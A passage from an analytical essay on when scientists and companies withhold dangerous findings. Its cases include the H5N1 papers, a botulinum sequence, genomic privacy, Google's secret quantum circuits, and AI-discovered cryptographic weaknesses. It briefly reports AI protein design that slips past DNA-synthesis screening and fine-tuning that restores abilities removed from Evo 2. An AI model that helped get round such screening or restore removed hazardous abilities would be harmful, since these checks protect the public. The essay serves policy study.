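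Redaction would also have disappointed people who had relied on openness. Both teams had received virus samples through a WHO network supplied by countries with outbreaks. Under an agreement that WHO members adopted in 2011, countries share viruses and receive some of the resulting benefits. If the United States had kept the details secret, some of the countries most at risk might have gone without findings based on viruses from their own region.

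The Geneva group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. It preferred full publication, after a review of the safety issues and an effort to explain the research to the public.

### The second review

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, once Fouchier had made some scientific clarifications. The testimony and the board's own report, NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), give several reasons for the change:

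- The hazard looked smaller. Most members concluded that the mutations in the revised papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the work, told senators that many people had wrongly believed the airborne virus killed the ferrets that caught it.
- The benefit looked larger. Unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the field suggested that health officials could use the mutations to recognize dangerous strains and prepare vaccines.
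- Secrecy looked more harmful. After a classified briefing, many members had the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, while withholding would probably damage fragile international cooperation on flu.
- Oversight had improved. The government issued a new policy on the first day of the meeting, under which funders would look for dangerous research much earlier than the publication stage.

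Only the first reason and part of the classified briefing concern how dangerous the papers were. The damage to cooperation is still a legitimate consideration, since a pandemic is harder to detect when countries stop sharing viruses. The new oversight policy is a weaker reason because it could prevent future surprises but did not address the two finished papers.

Berns also thought the failure to find a way of sharing the details mattered. It removed the compromise the board had chosen in December, though the hazard was unchanged. A member who still preferred redaction now had to choose between full publication and withholding the details from everyone, including the people working on defences.

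The NIH's director and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The pause in experiments was planned for 60 days but lasted until 23 January 2013, when forty scientists declared it over, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). GBH's *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research* (2013) reported that researchers with US funding still had to wait for new government guidelines. The pause in experiments, which scientists could end at any time, therefore lasted longer than the delay to the papers, which nobody could recall once they were published.

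### The case against publishing Fouchier's paper

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper would help someone do harm in the near term. Unlike the majority, they read the data as showing viruses that spread through the air and appeared as dangerous as the original strain. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because that team had worked with less virulent strains.

The dissenters also expected less benefit. H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so officials searching for the laboratory mutations could overlook more important ones. And surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread, even if officials had a list of mutations to look for.

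One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, criticised the review itself in a letter to the NIH. He wrote that the agency had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", although without a sinister motive. He said the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. He also called the classified briefing incomplete because it ignored irresponsible researchers who might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories. CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes, reported these charges in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Maher reported the letter independently for *Nature* in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

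The NIH rejected the accusation. Amy Patterson, the official Osterholm had written to, replied that the board had received a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and that Osterholm had not commented on it. She said that the members were experts chosen for their impartiality, that the WHO and the US agriculture department had sent people who knew about surveillance, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. She also pointed out that the board was judging revised papers, so it had not simply reconsidered its old decision (CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012)).

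On 4 March 2012, more than three weeks before the second review, Fauci wrote to a senior colleague that the board's decision was wrong and that, if the board kept to it, research on flu transmissibility had "a very serious problem". He asked the colleague to delete the email, which became public in 2026. *Fauci told aide to delete email about risky research* (Stieber, 2026) reports that it was released by Senator Rand Paul, who has referred Fauci for prosecution, and that Fauci did not respond to a request for comment. The email shows that the head of the funding institute wanted a different decision, but not that he influenced the agenda. He had also defended the research publicly.

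Ehrlich, another dissenter, thought the structure was at fault because a funding agency has a stake in publicizing research it considered important enough to pay for. Ehrlich proposed an independent commission that would have its own staff and budget, call its own meetings and set its own agenda. The agency that funded a project would have only a limited part in discussing it.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the majority or the dissenters read Fouchier's data correctly, but they can judge the timing. A third of the voting members thought the paper was immediately dangerous, and the dispute depended on a question that experts with no stake in flu research could have examined further. Waiting a few more months would have delayed help for surveillance, though the dissenters doubted that this help would come quickly anyway. A delay would have hindered mainly less skilled people, since a skilled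 scientist could probably have reconstructed the redacted parts. The decision to publish was defensible, but the board could have waited for better advice.

### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported a new botulinum toxin from a sick baby, then thought to be untreatable. They meant to withhold its genetic sequence until an antitoxin was available, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors must deposit such sequences in a public database. The journal's deputy editor knew of no precedent in the life sciences, though there had been similar cases in cryptography, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

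In principle, this was a model redaction because it covered one item and the journal said it would end once an antitoxin existed. That December, Casadevall and colleagues praised it as responsible publishing but asked how other scientists would get the data and whether the secrecy had an expiry date.

In practice the researchers withheld the bacterium as well as the sequence. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had first asked for the bacterium in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014. Government scientists wanted it so they could test whether the national stockpile of antitoxin worked. By September 2012 an NIH official was frustrated enough to tell Stephen Arnon, who led the California team, that he was ready to "declare defeat". University specialists in Germany and Wisconsin also asked for the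 bacterium or its sequence, without success.

It was also unclear who had decided to withhold the sequence. The journal's editors wrote that the researchers had consulted federal agencies and "received approval" to publish without it. But Korch, writing for the US health department in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (2014), said that the government had neither reviewed the manuscripts nor recommended withholding anything. The California department then admitted that it had wrongly told the media that federal agencies were behind the decision. Arnon had proposed withholding the sequence, and the journal had agreed.

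The sequence stayed secret for 14 months. When CDC scientists finally obtained the bacterium, they found in early tests that existing antitoxin neutralized the toxin, which turned out to be a hybrid of two known types. In December 2014, Food and Drug Administration scientists who knew of those results published the sequence. They had to determine it again because the California researchers had not released theirs. The CDC team published its full results in June 2015. CIDRAP News reported that one member of the team guessed the California researchers had used an older, weaker antitoxin.

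The condition for ending the secrecy was badly chosen. The journal was waiting for a new antitoxin, but nobody needed one. The important question was whether the existing antitoxin worked, and the California researchers were withholding the bacterium from the people who could find out. If the CDC had received the bacterium when it first asked, it might have answered the question before the papers came out. An organization that withholds a result until a defence exists therefore has to give the people working on defences what they need.

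Keim, writing in 2015, still approved of publishing the warning without the sequence, but objected to withholding the sequence from everyone. The researchers could have shared it under confidentiality agreements, or given it to a neutral third party and set a date for its release. Keim added that it would be unethical to obstruct competitors for "personal, professional or commercial motives". Nobody has shown that Arnon had such a motive. A friend of his, an army scientist, told NPR that Arnon acted out of conviction, fearing that the information could be used against the United States. The department said it seldom found anything of this kind and had chosen to proceed carefully.

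Another option was to delay the papers. A reviewer for the journal had suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing everything, because without the sequence the paper had little value for medicine or defence. Fouchier also asked "Why rush now?" in an article by Branswell. The journal's editors thought doctors and scientists should hear about the toxin promptly. That was sound, since a doctor can watch for an unusual case without knowing the sequence, but it didn't justify keeping the bacterium from the CDC.

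### Ten years without open genomic summaries

In 2008 the NIH withheld data to protect people's privacy. It had been publishing summary results from studies that looked for genetic variants linked to disease. These summaries showed how common each variant was among patients and among healthy volunteers but contained no individual records, so researchers assumed the data were anonymous.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this assumption was wrong. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 30% in a study of 1,000 patients. Replacing an average participant with someone who has two copies raises that frequency to 30.07%. That change is too small to reveal anything alone, but a study covers hundreds of thousands of variants, and many such shifts in the same direction can show that a particular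 person took part. Someone who already had that person's genetic data could then learn that the person was in the group with the disease.

In August 2008, the month the paper appeared, the NIH moved the summaries from open to controlled access. Researchers could still apply to use them, as they already did for individual records. The NIH made the decision itself, and other institutions that held such data took similar steps. The NIH could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

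The NIH restored open access to most summaries in November 2018, after asking for public comment. Nobody had refuted Homer and colleagues' basic finding, but the NIH had concluded that the risk to participants was low and that researchers would benefit from easier access. It kept controls on studies that the submitting institutions considered sensitive, such as those of small communities or stigmatized conditions.

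The NIH's original decision to restrict access was easy to justify, because participants had given their DNA on the understanding that the NIH would protect their privacy, and a commitment to share data with researchers could not override that. Controlled access was also less restrictive than withholding the data entirely. It is harder to explain why the restriction on low-risk studies lasted ten years. The NIH could have exempted those studies much earlier, but it had set no date for reviewing the restriction.

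### Graded access and missing data in AI biology

In 2012 nobody would take responsibility for sharing the H5N1 details with selected people, but by 2025 an organization was willing to do something similar for AI research. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous material. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues, a Microsoft-led team, reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often failed to recognize them. They told the software's developers first and worked with them on a fix. The improved software caught an average of about 97% of the designs most likely to work, so some could still get through.

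The team published its findings in *Science* but withheld the most hazardous data and code. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds this material in tiers by hazard. It checks who applicants are and why they need the material, and approved applicants sign an agreement. Microsoft provided money to keep the service running. The arrangement also covers how to release material that is no longer hazardous and who takes over if the nonprofit closes.

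This arrangement answers most of the questions that the Geneva meeting could not, at least for one paper. Somebody has agreed to hold the material, decide who gets it and pay for the work. It also avoids the mistake made in the botulinum case, because the people building defences had the details before the public heard about the problem. But outsiders still have to trust the nonprofit's choice of applicants. Publishing the number of requests, refusals and delays would let them check whether legitimate researchers are getting access.

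Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data from the start. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, released the biological model Evo 2 with its weights, code and training data. The training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, so the model performed poorly on those viruses. This was not a reversal, because the institute announced the exclusion with the release and published what it had built.

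Excluding the data has the same weaknesses as Moonshot's filter for cyberattack material. The excluded genomes are mostly public, and researchers have since shown that further training can restore some of the lost ability.

If models can learn dangerous abilities from public data, limiting access to the data may work better than limiting access to each model. In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed a system of Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most biological data would stay open, with tighter controls on a small share of new data, chiefly data that could teach a model how genetic changes in a pathogen affect traits such as how easily it spreads.

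Under such a system, scientists would know the rules before they collected the data, so fewer people would rely on openness that was later withdrawn. It could do little about data that are already public, and it would face the H5N1 problem on a larger scale. A country that reports an outbreak would reasonably object if foreign officials decided whether its own scientists could see the results. The benefit of each restriction also depends on how much risk the data add, which is hard to estimate when the main danger is what a future model might learn from them.

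### Who gains from closing

The NIH could not sell access to the H5N1 papers, as a company can when it closes a model, and *Science* and *Nature* stood to lose two widely discussed articles. Scientists' careers also depend on publishing. Lewis and colleagues point out that researchers seldom get tenure for papers they withhold, and that funders increasingly require them to make their data public.

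A safety explanation is therefore usually stronger evidence when it comes from a public funder or a journal than when it comes from a company. When a company closes something, outsiders should ask whether it exaggerated the danger, but they should also ask, as Osterholm and Ehrlich did, whether a funder played down the danger when it decided that its own research was safe to publish.

Public bodies can still gain from secrecy. A laboratory that does not share a rare bacterium keeps a lead over its rivals. Officials may also fear being blamed for a leak more than for slow research, because it is usually easier to identify who caused a leak than who delayed a treatment by a year. That fear can prolong a restriction even when nobody profits from it. A public body therefore needs a review date as much as a company does, and a reviewer who would not be blamed for either a leak or a delay.

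## Cryptography: prepublication review, hidden circuits and undisclosed weaknesses

More than thirty years before the dispute over the H5N1 papers, American cryptographers were arguing with their government about what they could publish. As with the flu papers, the official body that wanted a say in publication had its own interest in the outcome.

### Voluntary review

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers planned a symposium that included papers on powerful new encryption schemes. It received a letter warning that presenting them might violate the law on arms exports. The writer gave only a home address but was later found to work for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the institute went ahead, though professors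 presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action. The NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that the employee had written on his own initiative.

The Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep the principles of an encryption device he had invented secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order came months after the university applied for a patent on the device. The office gave no reason or end date and did not say how to appeal. The government withdrew the order in June 1978 after public protests.

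In 1980 the NSA also objected to research proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, because it thought publishing the likely results would harm national security. The National Science Foundation funded both anyway. It required Adleman to wait up to 60 days before publishing any result that might need classifying, while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, considered such a condition unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

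The agency had reason to worry that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, or discover that their existing codes were weak. Encryption equipment stays in use for decades, so a published advance could also shorten the useful life of machines the United States still relied on. But businesses needed good encryption to protect against fraud and sabotage, and Wallerstein notes that too much secrecy could therefore harm national security as well.

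The American Council on Education formed a nine-member group in 1980 to look for a compromise. The members, who included the NSA's general counsel, rejected compulsory review, partly because without access to secret information they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Around 1981 they recommended a trial of voluntary review, which authors and publishers could ignore. The NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal, and would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

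Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, that voluntary review might be a step toward compulsory review, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as support for government controls.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and in both cases everyone involved accepted the outcome. That record covers only the first papers, in a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would reach a journal before the agency could respond. The voluntary system had not yet been tested on a result that was both very dangerous and very attractive to publish.

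### Why cryptographers publish attacks

Nobody has proved that the public-key systems protecting the internet are unbreakable. Cryptographers trust a system mainly because capable people have publicly tried for years to break it and failed. A published attack on a weak system lets people replace it, and a failed attack on a strong one gives them more reason to keep it. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, bases confidence in a system on its ability to withstand scrutiny, which is different from having no known attacks.

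This reasoning depends on researchers reporting what they find. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system has a serious weakness, and that each of five teams would have a 30% chance of finding it. If every team publishes its discoveries and none reports a weakness, the chance that the system is weak falls to about 4%. If a team that finds a weakness keeps it secret half the time, the same lack of reports lowers the chance only to about 10%. Users then have less reason to trust any system, including those that nobody has broken.

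Coordinated disclosure is harder in cryptography than in ordinary software, because banks, governments, websites and device makers all have to replace a broken system. Replacing it also doesn't protect messages already encrypted with it. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

### Google's reasons for hiding its circuits

Google Quantum AI departed from this norm in March 2026, when it withheld its circuits for attacking elliptic curve cryptography. It had published full details of its earlier methods for breaking RSA. The team found that a quantum computer could break an elliptic curve key with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate.

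No quantum computer that can break Bitcoin's cryptography exists, but Babbush and colleagues estimated that a fast one could work out a user's private key about nine minutes after the user revealed the matching public key in a payment. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect the money first.

Gidney, a co-author, found the central improvement around mid-2025 and expected to publish it like earlier ones. But some people, whom Gidney does not name, objected. They worried that a large quantum computer might arrive within a few years, before some companies had replaced their old cryptography, and that details of the attack could then help attackers more than defenders. Gidney thought such an early arrival unlikely but gave it more than a 10% chance, high enough to matter to anyone responsible for security. The team eventually agreed to publish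 how much computing the attack would require and keep the circuits secret.

In the paper, the team argued that the resources needed for an attack had to be public because people who overestimated them would put off moving to safer systems. It also worried that an alarming estimate without evidence could do damage even if it was wrong, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. The team therefore wanted a way to prove its numbers without publishing the circuits.

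Google's redaction was better than the one in the botulinum case, where people working on a defence could not get the material they needed. Google's team withheld the attack's design but published roughly how large a quantum computer would have to be to threaten elliptic curve cryptography. People planning to replace that cryptography need the size estimate but not the design.

The team's argument was weaker when it described its decision as ordinary responsible disclosure. Babbush and colleagues pointed out that embargoes last longer when a flaw is hard to fix, and cited Google's own Project Zero among the precedents. But Project Zero's deadlines are fixed, and the team set no deadline when it made this argument. It did not say how many cryptocurrencies would have to switch before it released the circuits, and some can never switch completely. The team estimates that up to 2.3 million bitcoin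 are dormant and vulnerable, many because their owners have lost the keys, so it might never publish if it waited until those coins were safe.

Google had little obvious commercial reason for secrecy. The same team had published comparable advances before, and no company had a machine that could use this one. Google does compete with IBM, Amazon and others to build quantum computers, and a more efficient attack is a small advantage to whoever first has a machine that can run it. The team also discussed the disclosure with the US government, though Babbush and Neven did not explain what the government had asked for. On the available evidence, Google's decision looks like principled updating.

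### Checking a circuit nobody can see

Google's zero-knowledge proof was an attempt to keep the benefit of outside scrutiny. It worked roughly like this:

1. The team wrote a public program for testing circuits and gave it the secret circuit. It also published the circuit's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the circuit would produce a different fingerprint, so Google could not quietly substitute another one later.
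2. The program generated about 9,000 test inputs from the circuit itself, which prevented the team from picking inputs that it knew would work.
3. The program ran the circuit on every input, checked the answers and counted the resources that the circuit used.
4. The team published a proof that the program had completed these steps. Anyone could verify the proof on their own computer without seeing the circuit.

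The tests were demanding. Trail of Bits gives the exact number of inputs as 9,024. A circuit that was wrong on 1% of inputs would have almost no chance of passing them all, and one that was wrong on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,300 attempts. A cheat could keep making trivial changes to such a circuit until it passed, but would gain little, because the attack works even if the circuit is occasionally wrong.

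The proof covered only one part of the attack, a calculation called point addition that makes up most of the computation. The figures of 500,000 qubits and nine minutes also depend on assumptions about future hardware, such as error rates and the speed of the control system. Google published those assumptions, so outsiders could dispute them without seeing the circuit.

### The forged proof

Keegan Ryan, who forged the rival proof for Trail of Bits two weeks later, showed how much depended on Google's software. Google's two circuits used 2.1 million and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that take the most resources on a quantum computer. Google's original software accepted a forged proof with a Toffoli count of zero, and nobody could have told from the proof alone that it did not come from a real advance.

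Google's result still held, but until the team repaired the software, the proof gave outsiders less assurance than it seemed to. Anyone who had found the same bugs could have announced a frightening advance and "proved" it, causing the kind of false alarm the team had wanted to prevent.

Ryan concluded that such proofs move trust without removing it. Readers of an ordinary paper have to trust the scientists or check their reasoning, while readers of a zero-knowledge proof have to trust the programming language, the software that translates the program and the proof system. Experts can check those too, as Ryan did. If Google had published the circuit, though, other researchers could have tested it with their own software instead of relying on Google's.

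Ryan did not decide whether Google was right to withhold the circuit, since no one could judge that without seeing it. But Ryan thought a proof was no substitute for eventually publishing the circuit. A proof can persuade people to replace a vulnerable system, but defenders also use the technical details, and other researchers cannot improve a method they have never seen.

### Two months of secrecy

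André Schrottenloher of the research institute Inria in Rennes matched Google's circuits on 1 June, using slightly fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher had worked out the main ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Four months before the March announcement, the team had published a more efficient way to do multiplication as part of a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive step in point addition, so a careful reader could apply the same idea there.

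Gidney and the other team members knew this and did not expect the secret to last the year. To protect it, they would have had to withhold the earlier paper too, even though it was not about breaking codes. Davida raised essentially the same objection in 1981. Basic research and attacks on real systems use the same ingredients, so an organization that wants to hide an attack may have to hide much of the research around it.

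Gidney gave three further reasons to expect such secrecy to fail. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is a small enough field that the number working on the problem could rise a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. And a proof identifies the people who know the secret, so a violent attacker would know whom to threaten. Bostrom calls the first two attention and idea hazards. Gidney had enjoyed trying the method but decided that its benefits were negligible and that researchers should publish openly.

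The timing supports Gidney. The circuits could not harm anybody until someone built a large quantum computer, so hiding them would have prevented harm only if they stayed hidden until then. The team expected the secret to last less than a year, so keeping it could help only in the unlikely event that such a machine appeared almost immediately.

There is still some case for withholding. Each improvement in these attacks makes the next one easier to find, so slowing the spread of one could delay several others. Withholding also did little harm to defenders, because they had the numbers they needed. But given the quick rediscovery, any delay was probably short, and withholding led to weeks of public doubt about the team's software and made its field less open.

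Not everyone on the team has taken Gidney's position in public. When the paper came out, Ryan Babbush and Hartmut Neven, who lead Google's work on quantum algorithms and quantum computing, recommended the same method to other research groups "to keep people safe". They wrote this before anyone had forged the proof or matched the circuits, so their view may have changed since.

Other experts have found the question just as difficult. Babbush and colleagues describe Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, as having recently moved between favoring total non-disclosure and favoring full transparency. Both positions are understandable, because the answer depends on how soon a large quantum computer will exist and how long a method can stay secret. In this case, the French circuits settled only how long the method could stay secret.

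### An attack that Anthropic published

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published an AI-discovered attack on one kind of cryptography. Within a week, it announced that it was withholding attacks on another. The two decisions are useful to compare because the same company made them at almost the same time.

The published attack concerns post-quantum cryptography, which is supposed to resist quantum computers. Several of the US standards for it rely on mathematical structures called lattices. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to find a new quantum attack on these systems. The company showed the results to several cryptographers on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November.

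The attack does not threaten anyone at present. Cryptographers who reviewed it estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of two of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 operations. Older attacks need far fewer and are still impractical. The new attack matters because it shows that making these systems larger in a certain way adds less protection than researchers had believed.

Other people could evaluate the work immediately. By the next day, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) had explained to software developers that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. This evaluation required far less trust than the Google case, where Ryan spent two weeks testing the proof and still could not see the circuit.

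Publishing the papers carried some risk. The reviewers expected somebody to improve the attack soon, and they did not know whether an improved version would threaten real systems. But the world is only now adopting these standards, so a weakness discovered today is much easier to deal with than one discovered in ten years.

### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

The US government gave the first official word of the other discoveries on 2 December. The NSA advised the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, in a text reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The agency said AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting systems in current use. It considered these, together with the prospect of quantum computers, "a significant threat".

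Other officials sounded calmer. Goldwasser notes that US authorities saw no immediate and widespread threat, and British officials, who confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, also saw "no immediate threat". But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, called the matter "a big deal" and advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

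These warnings do not necessarily conflict. The NSA protects secrets that have to last for decades, and an adversary who records a message now may be able to read it once an attack becomes practical. A weakness can therefore be urgent for the NSA without endangering someone buying a book online this week. But the public could not check whether this explained the difference. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. In March, Google's team had already worried that claims without evidence could by themselves damage confidence.

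Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that the discoveries were theirs (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards, posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

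They did not name any of the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks.

| Work | What is public | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google's circuits | Their cost, a fingerprint and a zero-knowledge proof | Whether a circuit with that cost exists, provided the proof software is sound |
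| Anthropic's lattice attack | The mathematics | The whole result |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's weaknesses | A statement that they exist, and general assurances | Hardly anything about the weaknesses themselves |

Outsiders have some indirect evidence that the weaknesses are real. Two competing companies reported them, two governments responded, and at least one company that had been briefed took them seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Doing this is expensive, so they would be unlikely to do it if they had invented the weaknesses. Anyone can check part of this promise by testing which encryption the companies' public websites use, but outsiders can't see their internal systems.

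All this supports the claim that something serious exists, but we can say much less about how serious it is or whether the companies had to withhold so much. Because they gave no dates, outsiders cannot judge how promptly they told the government. Because they did not name an algorithm, other companies with limited staff do not know which of their systems to replace first. Prince's advice to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are vulnerable is a reasonable precaution, but a very large share of the internet relies on them.

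### How much secrecy the danger justifies

The safety case for hiding these methods is stronger than it was for hiding Google's circuits, which nobody could use in an attack until someone built a new kind of computer. The companies have not said whether their attacks need a quantum computer. If the attacks run on ordinary computers, publication could let people carry them out with equipment they already own. The immediate danger would then depend on how much computing the attacks require, which the companies have also kept secret.

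The secret may not last long, however. Two laboratories made discoveries of this kind separately within a few months. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, but if they had, a third could soon find them too. The companies warned that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Even these two companies, which know the problem and have plenty of engineers, need until 2027 to finish replacing their own systems. Many hospitals, governments and small businesses will take longer, so somebody else may well rediscover the attacks before everyone is safe.

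This is a reason to use the time well, but it does not require immediate publication. The companies told the government early and encouraged everyone publicly to switch, so defenders benefited somewhat from the delay. But the companies gave no date or condition for publishing. They could, for example, promise to name the affected algorithms once the most important systems have moved, and to publish the methods later or as soon as another group finds them.

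They could also have borrowed part of Google's method at almost no risk by publishing a fingerprint of a full written account of the findings. Adding random text to the account first would prevent anyone from testing guesses against the fingerprint, so it would reveal nothing about the attacks. When the companies eventually released the account, anyone could confirm that they had not changed it. This would discourage exaggeration today, because readers could later compare what the companies knew with what they had told the public. The joint statement includes no such fingerprint.

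The government's part in the decision also deserves scrutiny. The NSA's job in 1982 was to break other countries' codes as well as protect American ones, and an agency with both tasks can use a secret weakness as well as warn people about it. Nothing in the joint statement suggests that the government delayed anything for that reason, but people in other countries rely on the same cryptography and had no say in when they would hear about the problem. The voluntary system of 1981 at least offered authors an explanation and an appeal to a committee on which the NSA's appointees were a minority. The companies and the government have described no such process for their discussions in 2026.

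The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supported careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if people need time to assess it and respond. But Goldwasser argued that slowing the research itself would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and so benefits from public confidence in cryptography.

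Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in support of looking for such weaknesses. They did not mention that Goldwasser also doubts that mathematical discoveries can be confined to a handful of AI laboratories. If Goldwasser is right, the companies should keep searching for weaknesses but also plan for their secrets to get out.

The companies had some private reasons to withhold the methods. Announcing that a model has broken real cryptography is good publicity, and secrecy keeps competitors from copying the methods. But the companies gave up scientific credit for what could have been famous papers, and an attack on the internet's security would be hard to sell lawfully. Anthropic also published the lattice papers, which threatened nobody, while withholding work that might be dangerous. This suggests that it distinguishes between harmful and harmless results, as a laboratory with a real concern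 for safety would, though two decisions are a small sample.

The companies also did not clearly break a promise. Neither is known to have pledged to publish attacks on cryptography. OpenAI's early statements about openness covered its research in general, but it had warned since 2018 that safety would reduce its publishing. Both companies are newcomers to cryptography, and they departed from its norm of reporting broken systems. That norm creates a weaker obligation than a pledge, but every user of encryption depends on it, usually unknowingly.

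### Reviewers from within the field

Cryptographers have begun to organize their own response through the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which offers advice on how to disclose a break, inform the people affected and plan for replacing broken systems. Its 21 members come mostly from universities and serve in a personal capacity. One of them is Dan Boneh, a co-author of Google's March paper.

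The group became public on 29 November, amid rumours about AI breaking encryption. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that a security engineer at Anthropic announced the group but insisted it was independent of the company. The group had not explained how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. Because it may have to assess Anthropic's secrets, it should answer those questions first.

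The next day, CIRG published its first statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which is the source of the estimate that the lattice attack is hopelessly impractical. The group recommended that organizations continue moving to post-quantum systems, because a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the old ones. It also advised them to choose the strongest settings they can support, combine systems based on different mathematics, and make each system easy to replace.

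The statement covers only the attack that Anthropic published. It came out five days before Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the other weaknesses, and the public has no comparable review of those from independent cryptographers.

The group also asked AI laboratories to report what they tried to break, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic had reported that it found no better attack on lattice systems that lack the special structure used in the US standards, and CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. But outsiders have to take the company's word for how hard it tried. A detailed record of failed attempts would let them judge its effort, and would help an attacker much less than a working method would. It would also restore some of the trust lost through secrecy, because cryptographers could again distinguish a system that had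 survived serious attacks from one that nobody had reported breaking.

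## Tests outsiders can apply to a reversal

Outsiders have to judge the December 2026 findings almost entirely on the word of the companies that made them. Governments ask for similar trust when they suspend people's rights in an emergency, and international law has rules for checking whether they deserve it.

### What a state must show in an emergency

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend, or "derogate from", some of its human rights obligations during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state must officially proclaim the emergency, and its measures may go no further than the situation strictly requires. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention mainly helps states that want to leave a treaty, whereas a state that derogates remains bound and must return to full compliance. *General Comment No. 29* (2001), from the UN committee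 that monitors the Covenant, calls the return to normal the state's "predominant objective".

Article 4 is short, so in spring 1984 a group of 31 experts in international law met in Siracusa, Italy, to work out what it demands, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Siracusa Principles*. Their text, the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), is not a treaty, but it gives outsiders much more to check. Four of its demands suit openness commitments:

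- Necessity. The state has to prove that the danger is actual or imminent, and its own judgement is not conclusive. Economic difficulties alone never justify derogation.
- Proportion. The severity, duration and geographic reach of each measure must fit the threat. If ordinary restrictions would be enough, the state may not derogate at all.
- A time limit. The state must end the measures as soon as it can, restore all rights in full, and compensate people who suffered injustice. Meanwhile the legislature must review the measures promptly and periodically.
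- Notice. The state must immediately tell the other parties which obligations it has suspended, from what date, for how long and why. If it does not, it may lose defences it could otherwise have used.

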